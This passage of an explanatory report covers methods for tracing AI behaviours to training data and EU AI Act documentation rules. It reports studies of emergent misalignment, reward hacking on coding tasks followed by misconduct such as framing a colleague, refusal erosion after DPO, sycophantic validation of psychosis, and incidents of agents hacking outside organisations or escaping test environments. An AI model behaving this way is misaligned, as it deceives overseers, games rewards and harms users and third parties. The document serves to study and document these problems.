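For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries. Rosser and Lee approximated H with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its part of H from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 281 trillion entries with about 34 million. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum, which is rarely true of language models.

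EK-FAC took about two hours on eight GPUs for 25,000 SFT examples. At the same rate, the full set of 2.3 million examples would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, and processing trillions of tokens of pretraining text would be far from feasible.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that real training data has no known right answer to check such estimates against. Researchers therefore plant a known answer in the data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

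| Method used to choose the examples | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC did little better than random choice, although it used the most GPU time of any method. Influence scores estimate the effect of removing a single example while all the others stay. If thousands of examples teach the same habit, removing the highest-ranked ones may leave enough to teach it.

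### Tracing a habit to preference pairs

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines an unintended behaviour in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

For 150 such requests, the researchers took the average activations for the new, harmful response and subtracted those for the old refusal. The mean of these differences gave a direction b, which served as the probe. For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the preferred one, which gave a direction d. The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two:

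score = (b · d) / ( |b| |d| )

In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. To test whether these pairs mattered, the researchers changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
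| Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Removing data from four of the 20 models that wrote it | 84% |

Removing the high-scoring pairs reduced the habit more than removing random pairs did, which is good evidence that the high-scoring pairs helped cause it. Goodfire interprets the result of the swap as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled. That is plausible, but swapped pairs also train the model to refuse, so the swap would probably reduce harmful responses even if the original labels were correct. The last change was possible only because the record includes which model wrote each response.

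Scoring the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model as judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To build it, the researchers sampled 100 answers from each checkpoint to each of 8,000 prompts, both with and without the extra instruction, for a total of about 3.2 million answers.

A high-scoring pair can still be a false lead, because any ranking puts some pair first. *Where do LLM values come from* used the same method to study why Olmo 3 became more willing to validate a user's psychosis after DPO. In the highest-scoring pair, the preferred response went along with the user, but in the lowest-scoring pair, it refused. The ranking doesn't explain why the first kind of pair had more effect than the second.

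Looking at the whole dataset may be more informative. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels compared the activation differences in the preference pairs with a direction for each value. Their predictions of how DPO would change Olmo 3's values, made without any training, had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

### When removing the examples changes nothing

Rosser and Lee also tried to remove seven habits that Olmo 3 7B seemed to acquire during SFT, such as using bold type and presenting both sides of an issue. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights on about 1% of the SFT data. They then removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest and trained again. For every habit except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random.

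Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" near words like "feelings" or "concern". Yet removing the top 10% of examples didn't reduce how often the model told users their feelings were valid. The researchers also deleted the asterisks that mark bold type from all the training data, but the model used bold type as often as before.

The cause probably lies earlier in the pipeline. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems still picked up most of the habits. Mid-training had already included chat data from Tulu 3, an earlier Ai2 dataset that Dolci partly reuses, so SFT may just bring out an assistant character the model has already learned. Consistent with this, removing examples worked somewhat better when Rosser and Lee started from the checkpoint before mid-training.

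By contrast, removing the relevant examples reduced refusal, and adding them to the coding data brought it back. Goodfire's successful case was also about refusals, so there is still little evidence that researchers can trace other natural habits to particular examples. However, Rosser and Lee's training was much smaller than Ai2's, and full SFT might teach some habits that their training only brought out.

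### Retraining from earlier stages

Ai2 tested possible mid-training datasets in small runs. A typical run used 5 billion tokens from one dataset and 5 billion from the web, and Ai2 compared the result with a run on 10 billion web tokens.

When the team added chat data with special tokens marking each speaker's turn, the model scored 0 on GSM8K, compared with 49.4 when the same data had no such markers. A control with ordinary text in place of the special tokens scored 46.0, which showed that the tokens caused most of the drop. Without that control, the drop could have been blamed on the chat format. The model could still do maths, but it had learned to put the new tokens in its answers, and the scoring program could no longer read them.

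Researchers can use smaller models to test parts of pretraining, such as a filter. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents five open base models with 1,707 checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day on eight GPUs, so researchers could repeat it with and without the filter. A model that small can show whether the filter removed knowledge, but not how it would affect a capable assistant's behaviour.

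### Source tags learned during training

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, train a model to name the source of its own behaviour. They give each dataset a tag and use every example in two forms. One is the ordinary prompt and response. The other has a debug marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the response. Training minimises

L = L_ordinary + β L_tagged

where each L on the right is the loss on one form, and β sets how much the tagged form counts. Afterwards, a developer who puts the marker before a prompt receives an answer followed by a tag.

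The researchers used four datasets for instruction tuning and a fifth for reinforcement learning. Averaged over the datasets, the tags were right on 95.9% of unseen test questions for a Llama model and 95.7% for a Qwen model.

A tag is correct in this test if it names the dataset the question came from. A correct tag doesn't show that the dataset caused the answer, which would require retraining the model without that dataset. A separate small classifier did slightly better than the tagged models (98.0% and 98.6%), so the tagged models may only be recognising each dataset's subject or style. When the researchers changed some questions to multiple choice, with a single letter as the answer, the tags stayed accurate and the outside methods failed. But the outside methods seem to have had only the letter to work from, while the tagged model also had the question.

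A tag can't identify an individual example within a dataset, and the method can't identify a dataset that nobody tagged. It also doesn't help trace a forgotten data filter, because the text the filter removed wasn't in the data to be tagged.

### Grafting an early change onto a finished model

To learn how a change in mid-training affects the finished model, a developer would normally have to repeat all of post-training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a cheaper approximation called grafting. They train the base model on synthetic documents, record the change in its weights, Δ, and add this to the finished model:

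θ_grafted = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

The part in brackets is the change that the original post-training made. Grafting takes one fine-tuning run, and developers can add the same Δ to any later checkpoint. Grafting's advantages held for the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Olmo 3.

Researchers more often train the finished model directly on the documents, which does more damage than grafting. After direct training on documents that mentioned invented companies, a Qwen model assigned a 53% probability to the fictional Tyrell Corporation being real, compared with 18% after grafting and 3% for the original model. On several measures, grafting also came closer to the results of real mid-training followed by instruction tuning.

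An investigator could use grafting to test, for example, whether training on more stories about evil AI makes a finished model more likely to attempt blackmail. A clear rise in blackmail attempts would show that such stories can have this effect, but not that they caused the original behaviour. A small effect would be harder to interpret, because grafting can weaken what the model learns from the documents. In Llama 3.3 70B, planted behaviours scored 42.5 out of 100 after grafting and 74.6 after direct training.

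Grafting also assumes that post-training would have changed the weights in the same way if the documents had come first, which isn't always true. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining left the finished model better aligned. Grafting would probably miss such an effect, because it reuses post-training that started from a model without the added text.

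### Repeating a result from a closed pipeline

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not repeat this with Claude because they had neither its weights nor Anthropic's training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

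The researchers chose Olmo 3 because its checkpoints let them add training at an early stage. After mid-training, they trained the base models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three ways to cheat. They then trained the models on 100,000 instruction examples from Dolci, and finally used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed the cheating. For comparison, they used OpenAI's gpt-oss models. These are available only after post-training, so the researchers had to add the documents after OpenAI's own post-training, an order that Nutter and colleagues found damaging.

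Both sizes of Olmo learned to cheat reliably, but the misalignment was inconsistent. One run of the 7-billion-parameter model had one of the highest misalignment rates, an average of 12.8% over six tests. It framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test and averaged 2.4% on the other five. A control model that had the same training without the chance to cheat also became somewhat misaligned, so it is unclear how much the cheating contributed. The evidence was stronger for the 32-billion-parameter model, whose misalignment rose significantly above its control's.

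Tests between training stages also showed that the documents alone increased misalignment in the larger Olmo model, before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had reported no such increase. Golechha and colleagues released their documents, environments and checkpoints, but not their training code, which depends on the institute's internal systems. Other researchers can therefore change one part at a time to find out why the Olmo results vary, but they can't do the same with Anthropic's original experiment.

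## European Union documentation duties: what developers must record

Ai2 chose to publish Olmo 3's pipeline. Companies that sell models rarely publish as much, but since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required them to document how they train general-purpose models for the EU market. If a developer fills in the official forms well, an investigator can later learn what kinds of data and training went into a model. The investigator is much less likely to find a forgotten component, because the forms mostly cover what developers intended and leave little room for detail.

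The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. It calls the company that puts the model on the market its provider. The definition excludes models used only for research or development before release. A developer therefore doesn't have to keep this documentation for an unreleased model, even if that model wrote training data for a released one.

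### What Annex XI requires

The Act lists the technical documentation that providers must keep in *Annex XI*. Much of it is basic information, such as the number of parameters, the licence and the energy used. Three requirements matter most for forgotten components:

- the training methods and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- "what the model is designed to optimise for"
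- where the data came from, how the developer selected, cleaned and filtered it, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and biases

The words "designed to optimise for" cover a developer's aims, not the results. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's rewards, it could have accurately recorded that it was optimising for user satisfaction. That entry would have left out the model's flattery, because nobody designed it to flatter.

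The same item also covers "the relevance of the different parameters", which is ambiguous. Elsewhere in the annex, parameters are the numbers inside the model, but nobody could describe the relevance of each of those billions of numbers. If the phrase includes the weights that developers give to different rewards, it could be very useful in cases like OpenAI's, where the company believed that its new reward signals had weakened the one that limited sycophancy. A developer could also read the phrase as a request for a few words about training settings.

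The item on data mentions filtering. It requires developers to record the method and the number of data points, but not how much text each filter removed or what that text was.

Providers also have some discretion, because the whole list applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The Act classes the most advanced models as posing systemic risk. Their providers must also describe in detail their evaluations and, where applicable, their measures for adversarial testing and for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". This is the closest the annex comes to requiring a separate account of post-training.

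### The Model Documentation Form

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. It turns the annex into a form for those who sign its transparency chapter. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can request most of the entries, and national authorities can obtain many of them through the Office. Downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, automatically receive a smaller set.

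| Entry in the form | Recommended length | Do downstream providers receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for | 400 words | No |
| Reasons for key design choices in training | 200 words | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | 300 words | No |
| How it cleaned and processed the data | 300 words | Yes |
| How it detected unsuitable sources | 400 words | No |
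| How it detected biases | 200 words | No |

These lengths are recommendations, so a provider can write more, but 400 words is very little for a modern pipeline. Solar Open 2, for example, went through SFT, reinforcement learning and the training of twelve specialists. A 400-word entry that covered only the specialists would have about 33 words for each.

The *Model Documentation Form* includes a sample entry for the training process, with one sentence on pretraining and one on post-training. The post-training sentence mentions a dataset of human preferences used for 10 epochs "to align the model with human values". The sample omits the dataset's name, who marked the preferences and any rewards. It would fit many chatbots, so an investigator could not use it to explain why one behaves differently from the others.

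Signatories must update the documentation when relevant information changes and keep older versions until 10 years after the model's release on the EU market. That is probably long enough for most purposes. Researchers were still studying the effects of C4's 2019 word list in 2026, seven years later. The rule's greater weakness is that it covers only the documentation, so a developer could keep all the forms for 10 years and still delete the reward code, the rejected text and every checkpoint.

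Downstream providers can also request information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and signatories normally have to reply within 14 days. Such a request could help a firm whose customer service assistant has started mentioning goblins. However, OpenAI published its explanation about five months after it first counted the goblin mentions, so a prompt reply might only have confirmed that the company was looking into them.

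### The public summary of training content

Providers must publish a summary of a model's training content by the time the model goes on sale. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pretraining to alignment. Providers must name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, normally the top 10%. If they train a released model on more data, they generally have to update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change.

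Providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources. They can describe the total amount of text as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The Commission deliberately protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", which would include most forgotten components.

The rules are stricter about text written by other models. A provider that trained on such text must name any general-purpose model on the market that wrote it and link to that model's summary. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, the provider must give some information, such as a general description of their training data where others need this to exercise their legal rights. This would help people investigating subliminal learning, who often need to know first which model wrote the data. But a model's name doesn't identify the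 system prompt it was given, which may be where the trait came from. The section also excludes models that only clean or enrich data, so it may miss models that pass on traits by selecting examples.

Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries. If they can't find some of the information, or finding it would take disproportionate effort, they must state and justify the gap. This reveals that some records are missing, although providers can report only the gaps they have noticed.

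### Modified models and broken chains

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the new version. It then has to name the model it started from and document only its own changes. An investigator can follow these names back through several companies, as long as each has completed its documentation.

Many companies that fine-tune a model won't have to document the change. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 treat a company as the new provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and fine-tuning normally uses far less. If a company fine-tunes an open model with 1% of the original compute and releases the result, the Act doesn't require it to complete these forms, even if its data has given the model a strong new habit. The next company to build on that version may find complete documents for the original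 model but none for the fine-tuning.

Providers of many open-source models are also exempt from the technical documentation, unless the models pose systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. The exemption hardly matters for a project like Olmo 3, which publishes much more than the form requires. But a developer can release a model's weights under an open licence and reveal little about the rewards used to train it.

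### Three components under the forms

The reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, which led to the goblins, would belong in the description of the training process. OpenAI could truthfully write there that reinforcement learning optimised the model for accuracy, safety and following users' choice of style. It would not have to name the personality, give the reward's weight or explain how the reward scored an answer. An AI Office official reading this would have no reason to connect the reward with goblins. The official could request more information, but would first have to suspect that a personality reward was responsible.

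Even a much longer entry might not have helped, because OpenAI found the link by comparing scores, and the form does not cover scored answers.

C4's blocked-word rule fits the form better. A developer using a similar rule should mention it under data processing, which downstream providers also receive. If the developer wrote only that pages with offensive words were removed, those providers would know that some subjects might be missing, but not how much text the rule removed or that many of the pages concerned medicine and law. The developer would not have to supply the word list.

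The public summary has a section on keywords and classifiers that remove illegal content. C4's list targeted offensive words, most of them legal, so a developer could reasonably leave it out. The name of the corpus is more useful, because if a developer lists C4 as a public dataset, anyone can look up its scripts and reconstruct the filtering rule, as Dodge and colleagues did.

This works only if C4 counts as a large dataset, meaning it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind that the developer used. The developer measures this after filtering. Suppose a dataset makes up 3.4% of the public text, and a new word list then removes 21% of that dataset and nothing from the others. The dataset's share falls to about 2.7%, so the developer no longer has to name it and can give a general description instead.

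The forms are least clear about reward models built on another company's base model. Christian and colleagues showed that such a reward model can keep some of the base model's values. The Model Documentation Form has an entry for "model dependencies", but it covers only models that the developer modified to make the product itself. If a company trains its own chatbot with rewards from a Gemma-based model, the chatbot is not a modified version of Gemma, so the company can write "N/A". It might mention the reward model under its methods for annotating data, but the form doesn't clearly require this.

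The public summary may come closer to identifying the reward model's base model, since its section on synthetic data includes "AI feedback through reinforcement learning". Read generously, this covers scores from a reward model. But a reward model that only produces scores is probably not a general-purpose model, so the company might describe it in general terms without mentioning Gemma. If the summary did name the base model, an investigator could immediately test, for example, whether the chatbot shares Gemma's preference for words about relationships. Adding a line to the form for the reward model's base model could resolve this.

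### Enforcement in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but not enforcement against providers of general-purpose models. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the AI Office's powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines for breaching these duties can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

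The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers. The whistleblower channel may be particularly useful here, because an engineer who remembers an old reward or filter can report details missing from the forms.

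The early requests focused mainly on other subjects. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluators and the monitoring of released models. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. Many developers had published only a thin summary of their training data, or none.

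Incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations then took up much of the Commission's attention. A spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The same uncertainty affects the documentation duties, because the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development.

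Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, in which the Commission would follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. This suggests that the Commission had not yet taken these steps. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which they want the EU to be able to verify.

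Verification will require more people. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. Even if all of them were experts in reinforcement learning, they could not search every model on the market for unknown rewards. They will probably examine training records mainly after something has gone wrong.

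### Voluntary formats

Researchers had proposed several kinds of documentation before the Act, and some are better suited to tracing forgotten components than the official forms. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., first circulated in 2018) lists questions about how and why people made a dataset, including whether they saved the raw data as well as the cleaned version. For C4's word list, that answer would be more useful than a description of the rule, because an investigator with both versions can see exactly what the rule removed.

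Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that list a model's intended uses and its test results, preferably broken down by groups of people. A card can record only the effects that someone decided to test, so a card for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have had no result for sycophancy.

Reward Reports, which Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, focus on objectives. The designers of a reinforcement learning system record what they want to optimise, how they measure it and what might go wrong, and revise the report as the system changes. A report on the Nerdy reward could have recorded its purpose, the prompts it applied to, the creature words once users noticed them, and the date of its removal, so the team training GPT-5.5 could have found this information in one place. However, the format depends on someone noticing a side effect and writing it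 down, and few developers of language models seem to use it.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. Two common software standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover models and datasets. CycloneDX can record a model's ancestors, and SPDX can link a model to the data it trained on. These records make it much easier to find everything a known fault has affected. If Anthropic had such a list for every model, it could quickly find all those trained on transcripts from models affected by its reward-code error, although the list would not have revealed the error itself.

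Public disclosure is still limited. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed both the indicators and the set of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index measures only what companies make public, so a company with a low score may still have internal records.

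### Secrecy, cost and effects

Developers have good commercial reasons not to publish their rewards and data filters. A competitor could copy months of a team's work in a week, and someone who knows a filter's exact rules can write text to get past it. The Commission accepted much of this argument when it designed the public summary.

But this is an argument against publishing detailed records, not against keeping them. A forgotten component is first a problem for the developer's own staff, who could use a complete record without showing it to anyone else. Regulators could see parts of it in confidence, as the Act already allows. The desire for secrecy can still make records less useful, though, because a company that may have to hand them to regulators or a court has a reason to keep them vague, and its lawyers may well advise it to.

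Storage costs little. Suppose a reinforcement learning run produces 20 million responses, averaging 5,000 tokens each, and scores them with 30 reward terms. The scores would take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the responses would take up about 400 gigabytes at about four bytes per token. Storing both for ten years at two cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $1,000, compared with roughly $2.75 million for Olmo 3's largest reasoning model.

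People's time costs more, because software can record that an engineer changed a reward's weight, but the engineer has to write down why, perhaps several times a day during an experiment. Some material is also difficult to keep, since users may have the right to have their conversations deleted and the text that a safety filter rejects may be dangerous. These duties would burden small companies most, so it makes sense to demand less from them.

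The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic support a different objection, that documentation records intentions rather than effects. OpenAI could have described the Nerdy reward accurately without mentioning goblins. Anthropic's policy was not to reward a model's reasoning, and its staff could have documented this in good faith while the code was rewarding it. More paperwork of the same kind would not have revealed either problem, and it might have made an investigator less suspicious.

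The remedy is to keep testable evidence, such as scored responses, the exact inputs to the reward code, samples of rejected text and the weights of reward models. This material would not fit in a 400-word entry, but the form could require providers to state whether they have it, how long they will keep it and who can give an investigator access.
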